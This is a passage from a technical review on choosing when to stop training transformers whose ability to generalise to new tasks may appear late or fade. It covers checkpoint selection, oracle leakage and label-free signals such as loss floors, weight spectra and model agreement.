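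The validation score stays high because a stored rule works for every input. Validation loss may even favour the later model. By the earlier estimate for 256 training rules, switching completely from the general predictor to the memorising one lowers the loss by about a fifth. Neither predictor depends on whether an input was in training, so validation loss would fall by the same amount while the model stopped generalising to held-out rules.

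This argument relies on ideal predictors, because the curves in He and colleagues' main text compare held-out accuracy with training accuracy, not with accuracy on new inputs to training rules. But Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their card game, where a language model kept improving on new hands under the original rule while getting worse under the new one. Ordinary validation data would, however, show the decline in Prakash and Martin's anti-grokking runs, because accuracy there fell on unseen inputs from the training task itself.

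### Two grammar tasks that needed longer training

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found the opposite error. One of their tasks, Question-Formation, is to turn a statement into a question. An example of the kind of sentence involved is:

The dog that can swim has eaten.

The correct question form of "The dog that can swim has eaten" is "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" The sentences in the training and ordinary validation sets fit both rules, so distinguishing them requires a separate test set with sentence structures that were not in training. "Out of distribution" here means new structures within one task, whereas in the arithmetic experiment it means new tasks.

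In the other task, Tense-Inflection, the model changes a verb's tense and has to make it agree with its subject. For each task, Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 blocks for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds at each depth. They then compared the accuracy on new structures at two points, the step where early stopping on ordinary validation accuracy would have ended the run and the end of training:

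| Task | At the early-stopping point | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Question-Formation | Below 40% | Nearly 90% |
| Tense-Inflection | Below 50% | Nearly 80% |

Earlier researchers reported accuracies below 20 per cent and concluded that ordinary transformers fail such tests. Murty and colleagues attribute those failures partly to early stopping and partly to the choice of depth. On both tasks, most runs of intermediate depth eventually passed 80 per cent accuracy, while the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. All the models were 512 wide, so the deeper ones were also larger, as in He and colleagues' experiment.

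The table uses the best depth for each task, which makes the final accuracies somewhat flattering. But this can't explain the gap between the two columns, because both describe the same models.

The researchers also looked for an internal property that would identify the best depth. Weight size and attention sparsity grew in all the models and did not distinguish them. A measure of how closely the network's calculations resembled a tree was highest at the best depth. The researchers used this measure to compare depths but did not test it as a stopping rule.

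### The same mistake in a benchmark

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, had already found that early stopping could hide generalisation. In COGS, one of their datasets, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test set differs systematically from the training set. The published baseline scored 35 per cent on this test. Its developers had checked ordinary validation performance every 500 steps and stopped a run after five checks, or 2,500 steps, without improvement.

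When Csordás and colleagues turned off only early stopping in the original code, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Further changes, including a different way of scaling the embeddings and a fixed learning rate, raised it to 81 per cent. Longer training therefore accounts for about 30 of the 46 points gained. The exact share is uncertain because the original set-up was very unstable. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced the baseline's accuracy to 2.5 per cent.

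After 50,000 steps, three versions of their own model with different embedding scales all scored 100 per cent on ordinary validation data, but averaged 62, 78 and 80 per cent on the test data over five runs. Once validation accuracy reaches its maximum, it can't rank models or checkpoints, whatever patience is set for early stopping.

Longer training is also risky, because on two other tasks Csordás and colleagues saw the accuracy of some models drop suddenly to zero and never recover. Models with fewer weights were usually more stable.

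Neither set of experiments shows transience, since the models generalised late and mostly kept the ability. But the ordinary validation score would miss a transient peak for the same reason it misses late generalisation. Two solutions can give the same answers on familiar tasks, so the score doesn't change when one replaces the other. Stopping on that score can therefore end training too early if the generalising solution forms second, or too late if it forms first.

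### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

Even with the right validation tasks, the choice of score affects the stopping point. Csordás and colleagues found that test loss and test accuracy both rose during training on COGS and another dataset. The loss rose because it grew more on wrong answers than it shrank on right ones.

An invented example with ten questions shows how this can happen. Early in training, a model gets five right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and five wrong, giving the correct answer 0.2. Its average loss is 1.06. Later it gets seven right, giving the correct answer 0.95, and three wrong, giving the correct answer 0.001. Accuracy has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average loss has doubled to 2.11, almost all of it from the three wrong answers.

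Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend using accuracy for early stopping. This is sensible if the model only has to give the right answer, as in modular arithmetic. Loss is still worth recording, because a rise on held-out rules may show that the model is becoming confident in the wrong stored rule before its accuracy changes much.

### Three ways to choose a model for new data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three methods of model selection, the choice of settings or checkpoints. They worked with image classifiers, which had to recognise the same classes in a new domain, for example in cartoons after training on photographs. Each method has an equivalent in modular arithmetic:

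| Method | Validation data in modular arithmetic | When it is a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | New inputs to training rules | When success on familiar rules goes with success on new ones |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Rules withheld from training | When the withheld rules and future rules come from the same distribution |
| Test-domain validation, or oracle selection | Rules from the final test | Only as an upper limit or a diagnosis, since a real user would not have the answers |

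Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets. With ordinary training on all the available domains, average test accuracy was 67.0 per cent under training-domain validation, 63.8 under leave-one-domain-out and 68.9 under oracle selection. The gap was sometimes much larger. On a dataset of coloured digits, where the link between image and label changes from one domain to another, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8 per cent with training-domain validation and 70.2 with the oracle. The oracle figure alone would greatly overstate the method's success.

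Leave-one-domain-out did worst, even though it is the closest to testing on new tasks. With ordinary training, about four fifths of its deficit comes from the coloured digits. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that this dataset has only two training domains, so withholding one removes much of the training data. The remaining domain may also represent the others poorly. Withholding a few rules has much less effect when there are hundreds, all drawn from the same table of coefficients.

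The withheld tasks should resemble those the model will be used on later. For a clinical prediction problem, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) withholds a whole environment for validation. In some experiments, the strength of a misleading correlation in that environment falls between its strengths in the training and test data. Similarly, for Goddard and colleagues' linear functions, withholding a band of tasks at the edge of the training cap might show when a model loses its ability outside the cap. A random sample of tasks from inside the cap would not show this.

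### What it costs to reserve whole tasks

Suppose a researcher has 256 rules with known answers and reserves a tenth of them for validation, leaving 230 for training. In He and colleagues' experiment, six-block models began to solve held-out rules with about 256 training rules, so 230 might not be enough for the ability to appear. The advantage of memorising after one example would also grow, from ln(841/256) = 1.19 nats to ln(841/230) = 1.30 nats. Because the training rules come in rectangles of four, it would be better to reserve six or seven whole rectangles (24 or 28 rules) than to break any up.

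The withheld rules can still be used for training if we find the best stopping step with 230 rules, then train a new model on all 256 and stop it at the same step. But the peak may come at a different step when there are more rules. In Carroll and colleagues' linear regression models, the best checkpoint came about twice as late with 256 tasks as with 128. If the timing were also proportional to the number of tasks here, the step chosen with 230 rules would be about 10 per cent too early. Cross-validation, with a different tenth of the rules withheld in each run, would estimate the timing better but multiply the compute needed for training.

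He et al. generated all their data themselves, so with 256 rules in training they still had 585 held-out rules with known answers. They could have used about half of these to choose a checkpoint and the rest to report its accuracy, without removing any rules from training. Reserving tasks is a problem only when labelled tasks are scarce, as they usually are outside synthetic experiments.

### How many prompts a check needs

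If a check scores one answer in each of m independent prompts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/m)

where a is the true accuracy. With 16 prompts and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points. To reduce it to 2 points takes 625 prompts.

With 16 prompts, a patience rule would respond mostly to noise. One lucky accuracy measurement could set a record that the model doesn't beat for many checks, even while its true accuracy is rising. With 625 prompts, the rule could easily detect a 10-point fall.

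The larger check would add negligible time. A full prompt has 96 tokens, so 625 prompts contain 60,000 tokens, fewer than the 98,000 or so in a single training step, and He et al. tested their models only every 1,000 steps.

The number of validation rules also limits precision. If a model's accuracy varied from rule to rule with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 26 rules would have a standard error of about 4 points, however many prompts the researcher used for each rule. This error matters less for choosing a checkpoint than for reporting its accuracy, because the researcher can test every checkpoint on the same rules and prompts, so that an unusually hard set lowers all the scores.

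A patience rule can end a run before the model has begun to generalise, even if scores on the reserved tasks are precise. If held-out accuracy stays near chance for the first 50,000 steps, a rule that checks every 1,000 steps and stops after 5 checks without improvement will probably end the run during that period. It is safer to train for a fixed number of steps, save checkpoints throughout and choose among them afterwards.

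### Why the best of 200 checkpoints looks too good

Checking a 200,000-step run every 1,000 steps produces 200 scores. The highest will be partly due to luck, as it may have been in Jin and colleagues' benchmark comparison.

To see the size of this effect, imagine a model whose true accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent, with fresh prompts at every check. On average, the highest measured accuracy would be:

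| Number of checkpoints compared | 16 answers per check | 625 answers per check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 54% |
| 200 | 83% | 55% |

With 16 answers per check, the model appears to peak at 83 per cent even though its ability never changed, and its later scores would look like a decline. This selection effect is one reason why a peak followed by a fall in a single noisy run is weak evidence of transience. An average over several runs at the same step, such as the curve He and colleagues plotted, doesn't have this bias, although picking the curve's highest point would bring some of it back.

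To get an unbiased score, the researcher can test the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that weren't used to choose it, preferably from different held-out rules. This works even if noise in the first score led the researcher to choose a checkpoint slightly worse than the best one.

### How did He and colleagues choose when to stop?

They do not say in the paper which score they used to choose the stopping step or the best seed for the phase diagrams, but their released code may show it.

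The researchers probably chose each checkpoint by its held-out accuracy. They stopped early to catch the ability before it faded, and ordinary validation accuracy would be unlikely to do that. If they measured held-out accuracy on the same rules that appear in the diagrams, they used oracle stopping.

In that case, the diagrams would not show the accuracy someone could get without the answers to the new rules. For six-block models with 256 training rules, ordinary validation might select a late checkpoint that has already lost the ability to solve new rules. The model would then move from the out-of-distribution generalisation phase to one in which it can only solve training rules.

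Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited their oracle to one test score for each of 20 combinations of settings, always from the final checkpoint, which ruled out early stopping. They also ask researchers to label oracle results clearly. An oracle that chose among 200 checkpoints from each of three seeds would have 600 scores for every cell of a phase diagram. Scored only at the final checkpoint, the six-block models with 256 rules would have counted as failures, because their ability had faded by then.

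Noise could also have moved the boundary between the phases. He et al. counted a set of prompts as solved at 75 per cent accuracy, which is 12 correct answers out of 16. If three runs were each checked 20 times at a true accuracy of 50 per cent, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one check reached the threshold. This applies only if the researchers took the accuracy in the diagrams directly from checks of 16 answers, without retesting the chosen checkpoints on more prompts. It is unclear from the paper whether they did.

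*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between oracle and ordinary selection as a measure of possible leakage from the test data. It recommends using several test domains because it is harder to fit them all at once. He and colleagues' 585 held-out rules provide plenty of variety, so the peculiarities of individual rules are a smaller concern than scores that are high by chance and the use of held-out answers to choose when to stop.

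### Stopping with a high learning rate

Under He and colleagues' cosine schedule, the learning rate is still about 85 per cent of its maximum at step 60,000, where the invented run above peaks and training would stop. This is eight to nine times the final learning rate. At step 100,000, the learning rate is about 59 per cent of its maximum.

A high learning rate changes the weights more at each step, so accuracy may fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. The low rate at the end of a run lets the weights settle, which often improves a model slightly. An early checkpoint has not gone through this final stage, so comparing it with the last checkpoint mixes the effect of training time with that of the learning rate.

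Restarting training with a shorter schedule would bring the learning rate down by the chosen step, but it could move the peak, because the model would learn more slowly towards the end. The researcher could instead continue from the saved checkpoint for a few thousand steps while lowering the rate quickly. Those extra steps could take the model further towards memorising, so the researcher would then need to check its accuracy on the reserved rules again.

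## How can a stopping point be chosen without labels from the new tasks?

Anyone who chooses a stopping point without correct answers from the new tasks has to assume something about those tasks or about the model. The safest methods use answers that are already available, because the researcher built the task or the prompt contains worked examples. Other measures, such as the model's confidence or the statistics of its weights, use no answers. Researchers have mostly compared these measures with accuracy curves from finished runs and have rarely used them to pick a checkpoint.

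### Why unlabelled data can't settle accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs from the labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs alone, even if we know both completely. We also need assumptions that leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels, so no method of estimating accuracy this way works for every kind of shift.

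The modular arithmetic prompt from the first section shows why. Its examples were (3, 5) with answer 7 and (4, 1) with answer 14, and the question was (9, 2). If rules have the form z = ax + by, the answer is 1. If they can also include a constant, z = ax + by + c, then 29 rules fit both examples and each gives a different answer. Suppose an early checkpoint answers 1 and a later one answers 20. The prompt is the same whichever family the rule came from, so we can't tell which checkpoint is right from anything we measure on it. Choosing a checkpoint only requires ranking the checkpoints by accuracy, but that ranking also depends on the missing labels.

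Even when only a few kinds of shift are possible, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine a classifier's error rate. Garg and colleagues describe two overlapping groups of inputs whose proportions change between training and use. This change could preserve either the probability of each label given the input or the distribution of inputs within each class. The unlabelled data fit both explanations, but the classifier's error rate differs between them.

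In practice we often know enough to rule out most possibilities. He and colleagues knew that their held-out rules had the same form as the training rules, so two independent examples were enough to determine the answer. The proof also covers any classifier, whereas a transient run may involve only two kinds of solution, one that generalises and one that stores tasks. A signal that distinguishes those two could be useful even though it would fail elsewhere.

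### Probe tasks with known answers

Without labels from the new tasks, a researcher can build test tasks whose answers follow from their construction. This is easy if the form of the rules is known, because the researcher can invent a new pair (a, b) and calculate every answer. With language, a researcher could take film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", replace the two labels with random words in each prompt, and check whether the model uses the replacements. Singh and colleagues used this kind of test when they reassigned labels.

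Such a probe helps only if the model loses the ability it tests at about the same time as the ability we care about. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a probe with swapped labels and a probe with randomly reassigned labels would have led to different choices of checkpoint, although both used the same characters.

A probe can also be too easy. Copying a label from the prompt is easier than working out a rule, so a model could still copy labels after losing the ability to work out rules. In modular arithmetic, a probe whose questions were all multiples of an earlier example would test only Ratio Matching, so it would not detect the loss of Modular Regression, which combines several examples.

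Astronomers have used constructed labels to choose checkpoints for a different purpose. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that separates real events in a sky survey from false detections. Some detections labelled false in the survey are real, so a model that scores well on ordinary validation data may have learned the survey's mistakes. The researchers instead add artificial events to the data and use the fraction of these events that the classifier rejects for early stopping and checkpoint selection, but not as the training objective.

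They acknowledge that this favours classifiers that are sensitive to real events. A classifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score on this measure alone. A test of in-context learning has a similar weakness if copying always gives the right answer, so the probes should include some on which copying fails.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt for a new task often contains correct answers. We can hide each answer in turn, have the model predict it from the examples before it, and check the prediction against the real answer. A transformer trained to predict every answer makes all these predictions in a single pass. A full prompt from He and colleagues has 32 examples, so it gives 31 scored predictions, one for each example after the first.

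This uses labels from the new task, but only those in the worked examples that the user has to supply anyway. It also avoids much of the problem that Garg and colleagues identified, because the scored answers come from the task itself. We still have to assume that the worked examples resemble the questions that follow.

#### How unreliable a few examples are

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested this kind of score with very little data in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They gave nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, five examples of each of 41 types of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each type, they tried to choose the best of about 12 prompt wordings using only those five examples.

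One method scored each of the five examples from those before it, averaged over all 120 possible orders. The other, cross-validation, scored each example from the other four. Both methods beat a random choice on average, but they closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen wording was better than average only about 55 per cent of the time, and there was about a 27 per cent chance of losing about 13 percentage points by choosing this way. Favouring wordings with more consistent scores did not solve the problem.

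Two checkpoints can differ in accuracy by much more than the wordings these researchers chose between. In the invented run from the previous section, accuracy on held-out tasks was 80 per cent at step 60,000, 70 per cent at step 80,000 and 21 per cent at step 160,000. If each checkpoint gave five independent answers, the one from step 60,000 would get more right than the one from step 160,000 about 96 per cent of the time. Against the one from step 80,000, it would win only half the time, tie 27 per cent of the time and lose the rest. A handful of answers can therefore be enough to detect a collapse, but not to find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

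Another advantage of checkpoint selection is that one checkpoint serves every new task, so answers from many tasks can go into the same score. Perez and colleagues had to choose a wording separately for each type of fact. With five scored answers from each of forty tasks, there are 200 answers, and at 50 per cent accuracy the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same task are correlated.

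#### Which answers to score

A model's early answers in a prompt may be poor evidence of the solution it has learned. He and colleagues' four-block model needed about ten examples to get close to perfect accuracy, so a score based on the first five answers might miss a peak that would be obvious in the last twenty.

If the loss rises through the prompt, that suggests the model is matching the new rule to a stored one. He et al. plotted the loss through the prompt only for the final checkpoint. Plotting it for every saved checkpoint would take little compute, since each needs only a forward pass, but nobody appears to have used these curves to choose a stopping point.

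### A floor for the training loss

A researcher who knows how the tasks were generated can calculate the lowest training loss a model can reach without information about which tasks are in the training set. If the model's loss drops below that value, it must be using stored information about those tasks. Gibson and colleagues used this value as a marker in their Markov-chain experiments.

The calculation has three steps:

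1. Write down the best predictor for tasks drawn from the whole distribution.
2. Apply it to a large sample of training sequences and calculate its average loss.
3. Compare this with the model's loss on the same sequences at every checkpoint.

For Markov chains with ten states, the best general predictor is the corrected count from the section on induction heads, which gave the digit 5 a probability of 3/13. If the next digit is a 5, the predictor's loss is ln(13/3), or 1.47. The floor is the predictor's average loss over many training sequences.

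For linear regression, the general predictor is ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues define its estimate as zero when there are no earlier examples and average the loss over all prompt lengths. Calculating the floor on the actual training tasks is safer than using a theoretical average. With 16 tasks, each a list of eight numbers from a standard Gaussian, the mean squared length typically differs from its expected value of 8 by about 1. The loss on the first answer shifts by the same amount, which could hide the effect of memorising.

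#### Where to look in modular arithmetic

Memorising 256 training rules lowers the average loss by only about 0.04 nats per answer, so a small error elsewhere in the prompt could hide the change. Almost all of the reduction comes on the second answer, where the floor is 3.25 nats and an ideal memorising predictor reaches about 2.1.

Loss on the second answer could reveal memorisation well before accuracy falls. If a model mixed the two ideal predictors with a weight of 10 per cent on memorising, its loss on the second answer would be about 0.2 nats below the floor. That difference would be easy to detect with a sample of 1,000 independent training sequences, which has a standard error of about 0.02 nats. Accuracy later in a prompt from a held-out rule would not have changed, because the general predictor would still determine the model's top answer.

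But a real network may mix its solutions unevenly. For example, He and colleagues' four-block model with 256 rules appeared to rely on stored rules after one example but could still learn a new rule as the prompt continued. Its second answer might well have crossed the floor while the model still generalised. A crossing therefore shows that the model has stored something about its tasks, but not that it can no longer solve new ones.

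The warning can also come too late, because a network that carries out the general method imperfectly starts with a loss above the floor and could memorise many tasks before its loss falls below it. If the model learns some specific rules before it finds the general solution, as He and colleagues describe, the loss could instead fall below the floor before out-of-distribution performance peaks. Gibson and colleagues used the floor to measure when memorising became visible, not to select a checkpoint.

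#### Why text has no such floor

Nobody can write down the distribution that all the tasks in a web-scale training set came from, so there is no best general predictor to compare with. A language model also needs stored facts to predict that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", so a low loss on that sentence doesn't mean the model has become worse at learning from examples. Another language model couldn't serve as the comparison, since its loss would reflect its own stored facts.

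### Measurements inside the network

Internal measures would be convenient because most need only the weights or the training data. A useful one would change when the model replaces its general solution, at or before the fall in accuracy on new tasks.

#### Attention patterns

Gibson and colleagues tracked four measures of attention as their models trained. One was the induction-head parameter, which records how strongly the second attention layer selects states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Another was the effective number of positions that layer attends to, which is three, for example, if it spreads its attention evenly over three positions.

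The induction-head parameter was high when the model generalised and low when it memorised, while the number of positions followed the opposite pattern. The researchers counted an induction head as formed once the parameter passed 0.45. They used these measures to describe finished runs, but a run could conceivably be stopped when the parameter falls back below some threshold.

This kind of rule requires knowing the relevant circuit in advance. In Singh et al.'s two-layer character model, the change took place in the first attention layer, so a measure of the second could miss it. He et al. did not track attention patterns during the training of a six-block model.

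#### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity introduced earlier, also needs only training data. But a stopping rule based on jumps in the coefficient would have missed some of the declines that Carroll and colleagues saw, because the coefficient showed no clear jump for the larger task sets.

#### The spectrum of the weights

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) looked for signs of collapse in the weights alone. For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which indicate how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. They then fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the density at size λ falls as λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density by a factor of 16 when α = 4, but only by a factor of 4 when α = 2, so a lower α means very large eigenvalues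 are more common.

According to the theory they use, α is about 2 in an ideally trained layer, and lower values indicate overfitting. They tested this on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps. The average α over two layers was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. Weight size, activation sparsity and two other measures did not distinguish the collapse.

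Their second sign is the "correlation trap". They shuffle all the entries of W and recalculate the eigenvalues. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so the largest eigenvalue should lie near the limit for a random matrix, σ²(1 + √(M/N))², where σ² is the variance of the entries. This limit is 4σ² for the network's 200 × 200 layer. An eigenvalue far above the limit is a trap, and means that the values themselves are unusual. The digit network had no traps at peak accuracy but several after the collapse.

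The timing of the fall in α below 2 is less convincing as a stopping signal. The 2025 paper describes the fall as an early warning of the collapse. In the extended version from 2026, Prakash and Martin place the fall just after the drop in accuracy. They treat traps as the main sign and write that traps have already emerged by the time α reaches 2. The average α was 2.9 at peak accuracy, so waiting for it to reach 2 would have meant stopping the digit network's training too late.

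α also doesn't always move in the same direction. In the modular-addition transformer, it rose above 2 during the collapse. Traps appeared in that transformer too, but they also appeared in the digit network when weight decay kept the collapse very slight, so their presence doesn't show how much ability the model has lost.

Both collapses occurred on new inputs to the training task. If a model stores whole tasks but still handles new inputs well, the spectrum might show no sign of damage.

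#### Expert routing

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The sequence of experts that process a text is called its pathway.

The researchers measured how similar different texts' pathways were by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of experts into another. They also measured how smoothly each pathway passed from layer to layer. Both measures used texts from the pretraining data and required no benchmark answers.

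Over four domains, including mathematics and code, accuracy rose as pathways became more similar and smoother. The correlations had absolute values between 0.92 and 0.99, while those for training loss were much weaker and varied in sign. (Anyone who reuses the smoothness measure should check its sign, because the published formula gives lower values to smoother pathways but the correlation table treats higher values as better.)

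These results are weaker evidence for a stopping rule than the correlations suggest:

- Li and colleagues sampled only ten checkpoints and calculated correlations only after accuracy in a domain had begun its sustained rise. Some of the rank correlations are 0.9487, exactly the value for four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tie, so very few may have remained. Almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few points.
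- Someone without labels would not know when the sustained rise began.
- They counted a text as memorised only if its loss stayed close to its value at the final checkpoint, which nobody can check during the run.
- They focused mainly on test questions that the model answered consistently by the end of pretraining. This removes the questions that it once got right and later got wrong, which are the ones that would reveal transience.

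The pathway measures may still respond to a decline in ability, but this experiment was not designed to test that. The measures also require a mixture-of-experts model, and He and colleagues' transformers had ordinary MLPs.

### Confidence and agreement

A model's outputs on unlabelled questions from the new tasks are more directly relevant than its weights. Two well-tested methods estimate accuracy from such outputs, but most of the tests used images and none involved held-out rules.

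#### Confidence thresholds

Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, assumes that a given level of confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well on old and new data. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled validation data so that the fraction of answers above it equals the accuracy there. If that accuracy is 97 per cent, the least confident 3 per cent of answers fall below the threshold. The method then estimates accuracy on the new data as the fraction of answers above the same threshold.

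On corrupted or newly collected versions of familiar image datasets, the estimates were typically within about 1 to 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were less accurate on new subgroups of the familiar classes, where the best version was off by 7 to 18 points on average, depending on the dataset, but still beat the alternatives. New subgroups are probably the closest of these tests to new tasks.

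In a transient run, memorising can make confidence misleading. The earlier linear regression example had only two training slopes, 1 and −1. After ten examples from a held-out slope of 0.4, the memorising predictor gives odds of e³² to 1 for a slope of 1 over −1. It assigns almost all its probability to a stored slope that is wrong, and more examples increase that probability. If a language model or an arithmetic transformer behaved the same way, the accuracy estimated from its confidence could stay high or rise while its real accuracy fell.

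In He and colleagues' models trained on few rules, loss rises within prompts, which suggests that this does happen. A confidence score might still detect the early stages of a decline, when the two solutions favour different outputs, but nobody appears to have tested this.

#### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models give the same answer. Their "out-of-distribution" data are mostly images of familiar classes collected or altered in a new way. For many such datasets, a model's accuracy on the new data follows its accuracy on the old data along a line:

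Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, an old accuracy of 97.7 per cent gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3, which corresponds to a new accuracy of about 90 per cent.

Estimating a and b from accuracies would require labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line as accuracy, and agreement can be measured without labels. When agreement on the old and new data did not lie on a line, neither did accuracy, so a poor fit is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. On one dataset of tissue images and another from wildlife cameras, the fit was poor and the estimates were wrong by about 5 points on average.

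They also applied the method to checkpoints from a single run, which is close to what early stopping requires. The average error was 2.2 points for a network trained on small images and 3.6 for one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. In these runs, though, accuracy on the old and new data had a linear relationship, which transience breaks. Using a line with a positive slope anyway would just select the checkpoint with the best ordinary validation score.

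The built-in check should give a warning in such a run. In the invented figures, the checkpoints from steps 60,000 and 160,000 must agree on at least 88 per cent of questions from training tasks. On held-out tasks they can agree on at most 41 per cent, because one is right far more often than the other. The checkpoints from steps 140,000 and 160,000 agree on at least 94 per cent of questions from training tasks and could agree on as many as 96 per cent from held-out tasks. These pairs could not all lie close to one rising line. But agreement is symmetric, so the check would show that the model had changed, but not which version was better.

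#### Agreement between separate runs

Agreement between two runs with different random seeds might provide that direction, if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each run is right on 80 per cent of held-out questions at the peak and 21 per cent at the end, their mistakes are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 28 numbers. The runs would then give the same answer to about 64 per cent of questions at the peak and 7 per cent at the end, and we could choose the point where they agreed most often.

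The same idea would fail in linear regression, because two models that store the same training tasks approach the same memorising predictor and so make the same mistakes on new tasks. In the example with two slopes, both would estimate a slope of 1 when the true slope was 0.4, and they would agree more as their estimates got worse. Garg and colleagues tested a method that uses the disagreement between two runs as its estimate of the error rate. On new subgroups of familiar classes, its estimates were off by 21 to 30 points on average.

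Training each run on a different half of the tasks would make shared mistakes less likely, since the runs would have stored different tasks. But it would also halve the number of tasks in each run, which could prevent the general solution from appearing.

### Which signals have chosen a checkpoint?

In a fair test of a stopping rule, researchers fix the rule and use it to choose a checkpoint before they look at the test answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) illustrates this procedure with language models that train on their own outputs. Its rule returns a checkpoint once a quantity called Cₜ has stayed below a threshold for two rounds. Across six runs, the paper compares that checkpoint with the final one and with those chosen by ordinary validation stopping and an oracle, scoring them all on mathematics problems. It also checks whether the rule stops at the same point when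 the amount of data changes.

*Neural Coherence* (2025) comes closest to addressing transience. The method tracks the distributions of activations, the network's internal outputs, across checkpoints for both training inputs and inputs from a target dataset. It stops when the two distributions no longer change coherently. Five target examples are enough to apply it. In one group of tests, accuracy on the target dataset peaked before accuracy on the original data, and the method chose better checkpoints than ordinary validation did.

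Those tests used large image models, and the target datasets differed from the training data in ways that may be visible in the activations. Prompts from held-out arithmetic rules, however, use the same 29 numbers in the same layout as training prompts. Their activations might start to differ from those of training prompts once the model's search for a stored rule fails, but this is untested.

| Signal | Has it chosen a checkpoint? | Evidence from runs where an ability faded |
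|---|---|---|
| Constructed probes | Yes, for sky-survey images | Fell in the character task, but different probes fell at different times |
| Worked examples in prompts | No, but it has chosen prompt wordings | None as a selection rule |
| Loss floor | No | Crossed in Markov-chain models |
| Attention patterns | No | Changed in Markov-chain models |
| Local learning coefficient | No | Jumped for some task sets in linear regression |
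| Weight spectra | No | Changed when accuracy on new inputs collapsed |
| Expert routing | No | None, because accuracy was rising |
| Confidence thresholds | No, only estimated accuracy | None |
| Agreement between models | No, only estimated accuracy along a run | None |
| Coherence of activations | Yes, for image models | Beat ordinary validation when target accuracy peaked first |

### A recommended procedure

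The steps below are a recommendation based on this evidence. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on a transient run.

1. **Save checkpoints throughout a run of fixed length.** Choosing among them afterwards makes it possible to compare several signals at each step.

2. **Rehearse on tasks with known answers.** Train a smaller run on similar tasks, reserve some whole tasks for testing, and record each signal alongside accuracy on them. Keep only the signals that peak or change near the accuracy peak. Fix the rule and its thresholds before looking at the main run. The step number from the rehearsal may not carry over.

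3. **Score worked examples from the real new tasks, if there are any.** Pool several hundred answers from as many tasks as possible and give most weight to those late in the prompt. Average the scores of neighbouring checkpoints so that one lucky result doesn't decide the choice.

4. **Add constructed probes.** At least one should require the same kind of reasoning as the new tasks, and at least one should defeat simple copying. If no checkpoint does well on a probe, it can't reveal a decline.

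5. **Use the other signals as alarms.** A loss below the floor, a change in attention or a break in agreement is a reason to test more checkpoints around that step. None of them has a good enough record to select a checkpoint alone. High confidence isn't a reason to keep a late checkpoint.

6. **If the signals disagree, obtain labels only where the candidate checkpoints differ.** Questions on which they give the same answer can't help to rank them. In the invented run, if the mistakes at steps 60,000 and 160,000 were independent, the earlier checkpoint would be right on about eight of ten such questions on average, and the later one on fewer than one. If even ten labels are out of reach, the score on worked examples should decide, because it is the only one of these signals that compares the model with correct answers from the new tasks.
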